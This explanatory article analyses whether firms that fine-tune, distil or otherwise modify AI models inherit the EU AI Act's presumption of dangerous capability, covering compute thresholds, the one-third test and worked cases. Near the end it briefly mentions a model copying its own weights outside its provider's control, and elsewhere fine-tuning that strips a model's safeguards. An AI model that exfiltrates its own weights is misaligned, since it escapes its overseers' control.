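# Whether fine-tuners and other modifiers inherit a presumption of dangerous capability

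## What is a presumption of dangerous capability, and what counts as modifying a model?

A presumption of dangerous capability is a rule that treats an AI model as dangerous once a certain fact about it is established, usually the amount of computation used to train it, unless someone shows otherwise. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act presumes that a model ranks with the most advanced in existence if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then meet the Act's heaviest duties for models or argue that the presumption is wrong.

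Few organisations train models of that size from scratch. Many more modify a finished model by training it further on their own documents, compressing it, or combining it with another model. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, acknowledged the gap and tried to fill it in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

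### Basic facts, presumed facts and burdens

Courts used presumptions long before anyone regulated AI. For example, if a landlord proves that she correctly addressed and posted a letter, the court will presume that it arrived. Posting is the basic fact and arrival is the presumed fact. The presumption is rebuttable because the tenant may still bring evidence that no letter came. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions* similarly defines a presumption as a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires once some other fact is established. It excludes "conclusive" presumptions, which a court must accept however strong the opposing evidence.

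How much the tenant has to do depends on the legal system. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which means bringing enough evidence to put the matter in real dispute, from the burden of persuasion, which means convincing the decision-maker. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *I.R.E. 301. Presumption in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The tenant needs evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the letter never arrived, and the landlord must then persuade the court that it did. Legal scholars disagree about whether this gives presumptions enough force. Prakken and Sartor's *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof* reports that some hold that counter-evidence nullifies a presumption, while others object that this makes presumptions too weak. The distinction matters for AI models because evidence about what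 a model can do is often mixed, and whoever has the burden of persuasion loses the close cases.

### The presumption in the EU AI Act

This part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act classifies one of these as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model) if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to the public at large, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

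Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, shows that the threshold did not change in that year's amendments to the Act. Lawyers call the compute the basic fact and the capabilities the presumed fact. The presumed fact places the model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to that class, without the presumption, if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

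Article 52(2) lets a model's provider rebut the presumption. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

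That wording seems to put a heavier burden on the provider than Idaho's rule puts on the tenant. The European Commission states in its guidelines that the provider bears the burden of producing evidence, and that the arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. A provider who only raised a reasonable doubt would probably fail. The comparison is loose, because a regulator's procedure is not a civil trial. The guidelines also do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

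### How to count the compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a single addition or multiplication. Two quantities determine most of the total for a language model. One is the number of parameters, also known as weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model reads during training. For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission gives this approximation:

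C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rule of thumb. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations to make the prediction and roughly four more to calculate how to correct the parameter.

An imaginary model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just over the 10^25 threshold. If a company then trained this model on a billion tokens of its own documents, it would use another 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the original compute. The company's model is over the threshold if all the compute that went into its weights counts, but far below it if only the company's own compute counts. Much of the difficulty with modified models comes from the gap between these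 two ways of counting.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%, such as multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. With that margin, the imaginary model could fall on either side of the threshold. The Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. But it is a single number that providers can work out fairly easily, and often in advance, because developers allocate their compute before a large training run begins.

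The count is "cumulative", so it includes computation beyond the main training run. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Special rules apply to some other techniques, including distillation and merging.

### What modifiers do

What counts as modifying a model depends on what a model is, and the legal texts are of limited help in defining one. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, which sets out how the parameters work together. An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On this view,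 modifying a model means changing its parameters or its architecture, though in practice it is nearly always the parameters that change.

The most familiar method is supervised fine-tuning. The modifier collects inputs paired with the outputs it wants, such as customer complaints with good replies, and continues training the model on them until it tends to produce similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the modifier supplies scores instead of example outputs. A person, another model or an automatic check grades the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

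Both methods take a lot of computation if they adjust every weight, so modifiers often train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the original ones frozen. The common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and uses W + BA in place of W. The thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original. The modifier can publish them as a separate small file, leaving the base model's file unchanged, or add BA to W permanently. The model behaves the same either way, so it would be odd if its legal status depended on that choice.

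Some modifications need little or no training. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. That cuts the memory needed for the weights to about a quarter and lets the model run on cheaper machines, but usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding values. It generally works only if the models share an architecture and descend from the same model.

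Unlearning is further training that aims to remove something from a model, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens, while keeping its other abilities intact. If it succeeds, the modified model may be less dangerous than the original. Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous, by adding a dangerous skill or weakening the safeguards that the original developer trained in. "Modification" therefore covers changes that raise risk, changes that lower it, and many that do neither.

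Distillation fits the word "modifying" least well. The modifier trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but need not receive any of its weights. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a general-purpose model from low to high and put distillation at the top, above fine-tuning.

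Measures at the low end of the same scale leave the weights unchanged. A company can write instructions for the model (a prompt) or change a setting such as the "temperature", which governs how random the outputs are. It can add retrieval, where software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. It can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, a company that does these things has built or changed a system but has not modified the model inside it.

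This line is not a very good guide to danger. The same weights may accomplish far more with a browser and a code interpreter than without them, and the European Commission advises providers who contest the presumption to include information about the tools they expect the model to use. But the line does affect who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had elicited the material.

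### The chain of actors

Four roles recur in this subject. The original developer trains the base model. A modifier changes it, and is neither the developer nor acting on the developer's behalf. An integrator builds the base or modified model into a product. A deployer uses that product in its work. For example, a laboratory might train a language model, a medical software firm fine-tune it on clinical notes, a second firm build the result into a records system, and a hospital use that system on its wards. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the medical software firm could also have built the records system itself.

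Provider is a legal status that none of the four holds automatically. The original developer normally holds it, including when it uploads the model to another company's website. An integrator can become the provider without changing the model's weights. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market and an integrator puts the model into a product there anyway, the European Commission regards the integrator as the model's provider.

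Who makes a change can matter as much as the change itself. When the original developer distils, quantises or merges its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. Different considerations apply when an outsider does so. It is not always obvious whether an outsider made the change, because many companies fine-tune a model through an online service, sending in their data while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

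### The three questions

The difficulty for modified models divides into three questions:

1. Does the presumption attach to the modified model, or does that model start afresh?
2. If the presumption attaches, who must rebut it: the original developer, the modifier or both?
3. If the original developer has already persuaded the regulator that its model is not dangerous, does that rebuttal still count for the modified version?

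Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, warned that it is not always clear what counts as modifying a model under the AI Act. The European Commission's main test is a rule of thumb that a modifier becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the base model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this threshold as deliberately high, so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive burden.

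Under a lenient rule, a modified model with new abilities or weaker safeguards can reach the public without any assessment. The original developer assessed the model it released and may know nothing of later changes, and the modifier has no duty to check. Under a strict rule, a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a model for a week would have to evaluate abilities that came almost entirely from another developer's training run, probably without access to the data or test results that would help.

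The choice now has legal consequences in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate their models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

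## When does a modifier become a provider under the EU's one-third test?

Only providers can face those fines. The European Commission notes on its AI Act help site that the Act gives duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, but that its rules on general-purpose models apply only to providers. Someone who fine-tunes a model and releases the result therefore has duties under those rules only if they count as the provider of that result.

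The Act does not say how much a general-purpose model must change before it counts as a new one. Recital 97 states that such models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and recital 109 adds that a modifier's obligations should extend only to the modification. The Act defines a "substantial modification" only for AI systems, as a change that the original provider's conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, if the system stays high-risk. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, calls it an open question whether the same reasoning applies to models.

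### A significant change, measured in compute

The European Commission draws on product law in section 3.2 of its July 2025 guidelines to define when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after important changes that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

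Any one of these is enough. A modifier who strips out a model's refusals adds no new ability, for instance, but may well change its systemic risk. The Commission does not define "significant". It offers an indicative criterion instead, which compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the base model:

C(modification) > C(base) / 3

The hypothetical model in the previous section was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would become a provider if it used more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens used less than 1/3,000 of that threshold.

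It is unclear how much weight the word "indicative" carries. The Commission uses a similar criterion, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and there it says that exceptions are possible in both directions. Section 3.2 has no such statement. But the Commission states the principle in terms of change, not compute, and says elsewhere in the guidelines that it will always have to assess individual cases. On that reading, someone who used 10% of the original compute to modify a model could become a provider, and someone who used 40% might not. In its *General FAQ*, however, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that read only the FAQ would think the one-third threshold was the whole test. The guidelines are more reliable, since the Commission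 has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, and Endal and colleagues also treat significant change as the overriding rule.

A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model takes on fairly light obligations. It must document the modification, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The obligations are much heavier if the base is a systemic-risk model, because the modified model is then itself presumed to have dangerous capabilities.

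### Why a third, and why a share

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to justify a provider's duties. It reasons that regulators and firms that build on the model will want to know how its properties have changed, so the modifier should document the changes. A modification that uses this much compute has probably also used a lot of data, so the copyright rules should apply. If the base is a systemic-risk model, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it.

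The last reason is the most persuasive, because it rests on who can know what a modifier will do. But it does not obviously depend on the size of the modification. A developer is no better able to predict what a stranger will do with a billion tokens than with ten trillion. The Commission also offers no evidence for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half.

The approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D explains why the line is a share of the base model's compute and not a fixed number. A developer who trains a model with P parameters on D tokens uses about 6PD FLOP, and a modifier who then trains all the weights on D′ further tokens uses about 6PD′. The ratio of the two is D′/D, which doesn't depend on the size of the model. For ordinary fine-tuning, therefore, a modifier crosses the line by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

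A fixed line would work quite differently. Suppose that it stood at 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP for every model. Someone modifying a model with one billion parameters could train on about 560 billion tokens before reaching it, and someone modifying a model with 200 billion parameters on fewer than 3 billion. The Commission wanted to treat models equally whatever their size, and not to discourage people from modifying small ones. (The line for a small model is lower in absolute terms, but so is the cost of modifying it.)

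The one-third test reduces to a comparison of token counts only as far as the approximation of six operations per parameter and token holds. About two of those six operations go into calculating how each weight should change, and a modifier who trains only an adapter can skip most of them. The modification then takes roughly 4PD′ operations, so the modifier reaches the threshold only after training on about half as many tokens as the original developer. In reinforcement learning, compute is even less closely tied to the amount of data, since much of it may go into generating attempts to be graded.

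The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that "currently few modifications may meet" the one-third criterion. It calls the criterion primarily forward-looking and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

Companies much further down the supply chain are also uncertain about the test. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company had written prompts and added retrieval without changing the model's weights, but it was unsure whether selling the platform under its own brand made it a model provider. It concluded that it did not, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, obtained a legal opinion on its role. Neither company would have needed to consider the one-third test if the boundary between changing a model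 and building a system around it had been clear to them.

### From fixed lines to a share

The fixed line in the example above comes from a proposal that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, made three months before the final text. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, open for comments from April to May 2025, would have set the line at a third of the legal thresholds rather than a third of the base model's own compute. The threshold for a general-purpose model was then 10^22 FLOP, so anyone who modified such a model with more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have taken on the ordinary duties. A modifier of a systemic-risk model would have taken on the heaviest duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25.

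The draft therefore had two thresholds. A firm that used 10^23 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model would have had to document its changes, but not to assess systemic risk. The final text sets a single threshold for each base model, and a modifier who crosses it takes on the duties of that model's class. The table gives the threshold at which a modifier would take on all the duties of the base model's class, for four hypothetical models.

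| Base model's training compute | Class | Line in the April 2025 draft | Line in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Systemic-risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

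The final rule is more lenient than the draft in every row, and the gap widens as base models grow. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the draft threshold was less than 1% of the original compute. The EU AI Office assumed that few or no modifications would meet even that threshold, and that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly.

The Commission also dropped a second route to the heaviest duties. Under the draft, a modifier of an ordinary model had to add its own compute to the base model's, if it knew or should have known that figure, and became the provider of a systemic-risk model if the sum passed 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office reasoned, soundly, that nobody would have assessed the original model's systemic risk, because it was not in that class. Take a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modification that uses another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05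 × 10^25, so the draft would have covered it. Under the final text, the modification falls below the one-third threshold because it uses only 31% of the base model's compute. The Commission could still find that the modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but it would have to make that case without relying on a compute threshold.

The final text also treats the one-third threshold as only an indicative criterion, whereas under the draft a modifier above it "should be presumed" to be the provider.

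The Commission does not appear to have amended the guidelines between July 2025 and December 2026, although it reserved the right to do so as the technology and market change. On 1 May 2026, its page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date, and that spring its help site restated the one-third test unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines both to 28 April 2026 and to 18 July 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion and conflicts with the Commission's own page, so these dates are more likely a mistake than evidence of a new text. The 2025 version therefore applies to enforcement, which has begun. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers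 on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

### When the modifier does not know the base model's compute

Modifiers need to know the base model's compute to work out what share of it they have used, and often they do not. The Act requires the original provider to record its computational resources in the documentation it keeps for the authorities. The European Commission's separate list of what the provider must give firms that build on the model includes intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about the training data, but not compute.

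A modifier may be able to estimate the original model's training compute. It can count an open-weight model's parameters from the downloaded file, but it also needs the number of training tokens, which the developer may not have disclosed. Endal and colleagues report that modifiers have difficulty making reliable estimates without information from the original provider.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. The threshold for systemic-risk models is the same as in the April draft, but it now applies only as this fallback.

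If a base model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the modifier knows this, the modifier becomes a provider by using more than about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the modification. If the modifier doesn't know, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is fifty times lower. The ratio between the two thresholds is the base model's training compute divided by 10^25, so it would be five hundred for a base model trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

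A thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed on average, would need about 96 days to reach the stricter line. Reaching the other line in the same time would take fifty thousand of them. So even the stricter line doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning. It could matter to a well-funded company that continues training somebody else's large model for months, and such a company is also the most likely to get the figure by asking for it.

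The fallback creates odd incentives. An original developer that keeps its training compute secret exposes its largest customers to the stricter line, so publishing the figure makes its model legally safer to build on. A modifier gains from any estimate that puts the base model's compute high. The fallback for systemic-risk models also moves whenever the legal threshold does. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, and that it had not committed to doing so. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, the fallback line would rise tenfold with no change to the guidelines.

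The 30% margin that the Commission allows for estimates makes the threshold less precise still. A modifier usually knows its own compute fairly well, at least from its bills, so most of the error will be in its estimate for the base model. If that estimate is 30% too high, a modification could use up to 43% of the base model's true compute and still appear to be under a third. If it is 30% too low, a modification that really used 24% would appear to be over. With errors of 30% in both numbers, in opposite directions, the true share could be as high as 62%. In the draft, the EU AI Office proposed to presume an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%, which would have lowered the 43% to 35%. The looser margin is realistic, given how well outsiders can estimate somebody else's training run, but the Commission would struggle to enforce the threshold against a modification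 at 35% or 40%.

### Whose modification is it?

The test applies only to outsiders. The original developer's own changes never make a new model, however large they are. In section 2.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or that others do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release.

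The AI Office's draft would have applied the same fixed thresholds to the original developer, so a company that modified its own model heavily enough would have had a distinct model, requiring new documentation and a separate risk assessment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, notes that in the final version the compute threshold for new models applies only to downstream actors.

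The European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model, whatever its name. It says it chose this rule "for now", for the sake of legal certainty. Developers constantly make small changes to models already on the market, and sometimes make large ones and sell the result under a new name. The Commission considers it hard, at present, to define which changes matter.

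Under the one-third test, a laboratory can spend more compute on reinforcement learning than it spent on pre-training and still have the same model, while an outsider who adds 34% to the original training compute has a new one. This difference largely makes sense because the test is meant to settle who is responsible. The laboratory is already the provider, so it must keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, assess the risks continuously. The outsider has no duties until some rule imposes them, and the test treats the modified model as new mostly to assign those duties.

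The asymmetry does matter for compliance deadlines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that a version released today may still benefit from that delay if it descends from an older pre-training run. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and improved it heavily in October 2026 would therefore have until August 2027. An outsider who made the same improvement in the same month would apparently become the provider of a new model and have to comply immediately. Endal and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem, because the outsider would have to comply while the original developer did not.

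Fine-tuning through an online service (an API) falls between the two cases. The developer keeps the weights, and if control over them determines who counts as the modifier, as a footnote to section 3.2 hints, then the developer is the modifier and the fine-tuned version is a further stage of its own model. The one-third test would then never apply, however much compute the customer pays for.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, treating the developer as the provider is sensible in many ways. The developer can inspect the training data, test the result and withdraw it, none of which it can do with weights that somebody has downloaded. But the Act's definition of a provider could also cover the customer, since it includes anyone who has a model developed and then places it on the market under their own name. A customer who designs the training, supplies the data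 and sells the result as its own product fits that definition rather well. The European Commission adds that deciding under whose authority a model is trained requires a case-by-case assessment, in which contracts may count. Two firms could run identical fine-tuning jobs, one on a downloaded copy and one through an API, and end up with different legal positions. Such jobs are probably far too small for the difference to matter yet.

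### Small steps and long chains

Section 3.2 compares one modification with one original model. A model can be modified several times, but the Commission gives no rule for adding up the changes.

The easier case is a single modifier who returns to the same model. Four rounds of fine-tuning at 10% each come to 40%, which is more than one third. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave open whether such rounds accumulate, but advises modifiers to keep a running total because the Act and the guidelines stress cumulative compute and the whole life of a model. Not adding the rounds together would be hard to justify, because a company could then escape the test by saving its work every few weeks and calling each stretch a separate modification.

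The test is harder to apply when different firms modify a model in turn. Suppose firm A modifies an open-weight model using just under a third of its training compute, firm B does the same to A's version, and firm C does the same to B's. If the "original model" is the version each firm started from, including all its accumulated compute, the final model can contain almost 2.4 times the compute of the first. If the original model is always the first one, the total can still nearly double. In both cases, the three firms together have used about as much compute as the original developer, or more, but none of them is a provider under the one-third test.

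The principle of significant change does not obviously help. Firm C may have changed B's version only modestly, and it seems unfair to hold C responsible for what A and B did. Yet the final model might be very different from the first. The draft included a rule on adding up compute, later dropped, that would have covered some of these chains, at least where the cumulative total crossed 10^25 FLOP and the last modifier knew it.

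A company planning a modification at 36% of the base model's compute can also cut the training run to 32%, just below the threshold, and lose very little performance. Any numerical threshold creates this incentive. The Commission's defence is that the one-third figure is only indicative, so it could still find a significant change at 32%. It is doubtful that the Commission would pursue such a case after telling the public in its FAQ that most fine-tuning is exempt. Two companies in the same group might also split a large modification between them. Section 3.2 does not mention corporate groups, though the Commission could reasonably argue that one company was acting on the other's behalf.

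Deliberate avoidance of the one-third threshold is probably the lesser worry, because so few modifications come near it. Endal and colleagues are more concerned about changes that need little compute, and so fall below the threshold anyway, but still substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks.

It is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for a modification that falls below the one-third threshold. Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines address this. It infers that the original provider implicitly remains responsible, even though it did not make the change, with a possible exception, drawn from the Blue Guide, where the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. That exception would be hard to reconcile with the rest of section 3.2. It would let a firm become a provider by relabelling a model it had barely changed, whereas the Commission writes that a modifier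 becomes one only through a significant change.

The inference also leaves the original provider with a duty it may be unable to perform, because the Act does not oblige modifiers to report their changes to it. Orrick therefore advises developers to use contracts that require customers to report fine-tuning promptly, allow audits, restrict certain kinds of modification and make the customer pay if its breach leads to a fine. Such clauses can work with paying customers, but they are much less useful to a developer that has published its weights, since it may not know who is modifying its model.

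## Does the presumption pass to the modified model?

If a modifier changes a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the result, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities (section 3.2.2 of its guidelines). The modified model then belongs to the systemic-risk class, and the modifier takes on the duties of that class.

It makes no difference whether the modification adds or removes dangerous capabilities. Suppose one company uses 40% of a base model's training compute to train it further on virology, and another uses the same amount to remove information about pathogens. Both inherit the presumption. The company that removed the information may well have made a safer model, but it would have to persuade the Commission of that.

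In the Commission's view, a base model joins the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even without an official decision, or when the Commission designates it. A modifier therefore does not benefit if the original developer failed to notify the Commission, and it may have to work out the base model's class itself.

### Inherited and earned presumptions

The inherited presumption depends on the model that the modifier started from. It is separate from the presumption in Article 51(2), which is based on the cumulative compute used to train the model in question.

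That total appears to include the base model's compute. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers who build on existing weights, "for example through weight initialisation", to count the compute used to produce those weights. This seems to cover fine-tuning, which starts from a copy of the base model's weights. On that reading, a company that briefly fine-tunes a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model has a model with a total slightly above 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. The only reason the company has no duties is that it is not the model's provider.

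Because a modified model's compute includes its base model's, any descendant of a model above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^25 FLOP, so the inherited presumption is usually redundant. It matters when the Commission has designated a base model below the threshold. Suppose the Commission designated a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP because of its impact, and someone modified it with another 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 8.4 × 10^24, so Article 51(2) would not apply, but the inherited presumption would. This fits awkwardly with a designation based on impact, because a modified version that nobody uses yet may have very little. The inherited presumption also helps when a modifier knows that the base is a systemic-risk model but cannot find out its compute, and so cannot calculate the total.

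### Four worked cases

The table applies both presumptions to four hypothetical modifications. In each, the modifier knows the base model's compute and releases the modified model in the EU under its own name. The one-third test is the only reason to treat the modifier as a provider, and the base model's class depends on compute alone.

| Base model | Modification | Share of base | Total | Is the modifier a provider? | Inherited presumption? | Total above 10^25? |
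|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 25% | 5 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 37.5% | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 39% | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |

All four totals are above 10^25 FLOP, but only two of the modifiers have any duties.

The 25% modifier does not become the provider of a systemic-risk model, although it used 10^25 FLOP, the most an entire model can use before the Act presumes that it is dangerous. If the modifier could neither learn nor estimate the base model's compute, the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and the same modification would make it the provider of a systemic-risk model.

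The modifier that used 37.5% of the base model's training compute exceeds the one-third threshold, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for this model. It inherits the presumption and also triggers it independently.

The 22% case has the strangest result. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so on the plain words of Article 51(2) it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless someone shows otherwise. But the systemic-risk duties fall on providers, and the modifier is not one. The original developer is a provider, but its model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is not in the systemic-risk class. On this reading, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the modified model, even though it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

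That is an interpretation, as the Commission does not discuss such a case. One could also argue that the modifier is a provider, because a change that takes a model over the legal threshold for systemic risk looks significant. This reading fits the Act better, but a modifier who relied on the Commission's FAQ would not find it there. The April 2025 draft would have resolved the question by adding the two amounts together. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed that rule because it would have stopped firms from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development between them.

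The gap is fairly narrow. If the base model took B FLOP, a modifier can add at most B/3 without becoming a provider, for a total of at most 4B/3. Such a modifier can therefore take the total past 10^25 only if B is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and the total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. If two modifiers in a row each add a third to the version they received, B could be as small as about 5.6 × 10^24 and the total as large as about 1.8 × 10^25.

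Synthetic data can widen the gap a little. For an ordinary model, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the weights. To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, it also counts compute used for such things as generating training data that the provider keeps private. If the 22% modifier spent another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP generating its own training data, the model's total would rise to 1.25 × 10^25, but the modifier's share for the one-third test would apparently stay at 22%.

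The 39% modifier is a provider, but it does not inherit the presumption because its base model was not in the systemic-risk class. If the base model's compute counts, however, the modifier's total of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP triggers Article 51(2) directly, and it must notify the Commission like any other provider over the threshold. A firm that read only section 3.2 of the guidelines might miss this and conclude that it had only the ordinary duties. If only the modifier's own 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP counts, it is well below the threshold. That seems the weaker reading, because recital 111 treats pre-training and fine-tuning as parts of one total.

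### What the modifier must do

The 37.5% modifier must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The period starts when the modification crosses the threshold or when the modifier learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run. By the same logic, a company that has booked enough chips for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP must notify within two weeks of settling the plan, perhaps months before the modified model exists. A company that plans to stop at 30% should still track its compute, in case it later extends the run.

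The notification gives the compute that triggered the duty, to two significant figures, and explains how the modifier estimated it. A modifier that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. The heavier duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, whether or not the provider has notified, and continue while the Commission considers any arguments against the presumption.

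The Commission's text is less clear about modifiers who become providers without using much compute. Suppose someone removes a systemic-risk model's safeguards using 1% of the original compute, and the Commission regards this as a significant change. Under section 3.2.2, they inherit the presumption and must notify the Commission. But the Commission's footnote on notification lists only one trigger for modified models, crossing the compute threshold. So they would have no obvious date from which to count the two-week notification period.

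Once a modified model is in the systemic-risk class, its modifier must carry out all the duties in Article 55, which include protecting both the model and the hardware it runs on. The AI Office regards it as a serious incident if a model's weights are stolen or if a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside the provider's control.

These duties are hard to reconcile with recital 109, which limits a modifier's obligations to the modification and makes no exception for systemic-risk models. The limit works well for the ordinary duties, because a modifier can describe the data it added without describing everything the original developer used.

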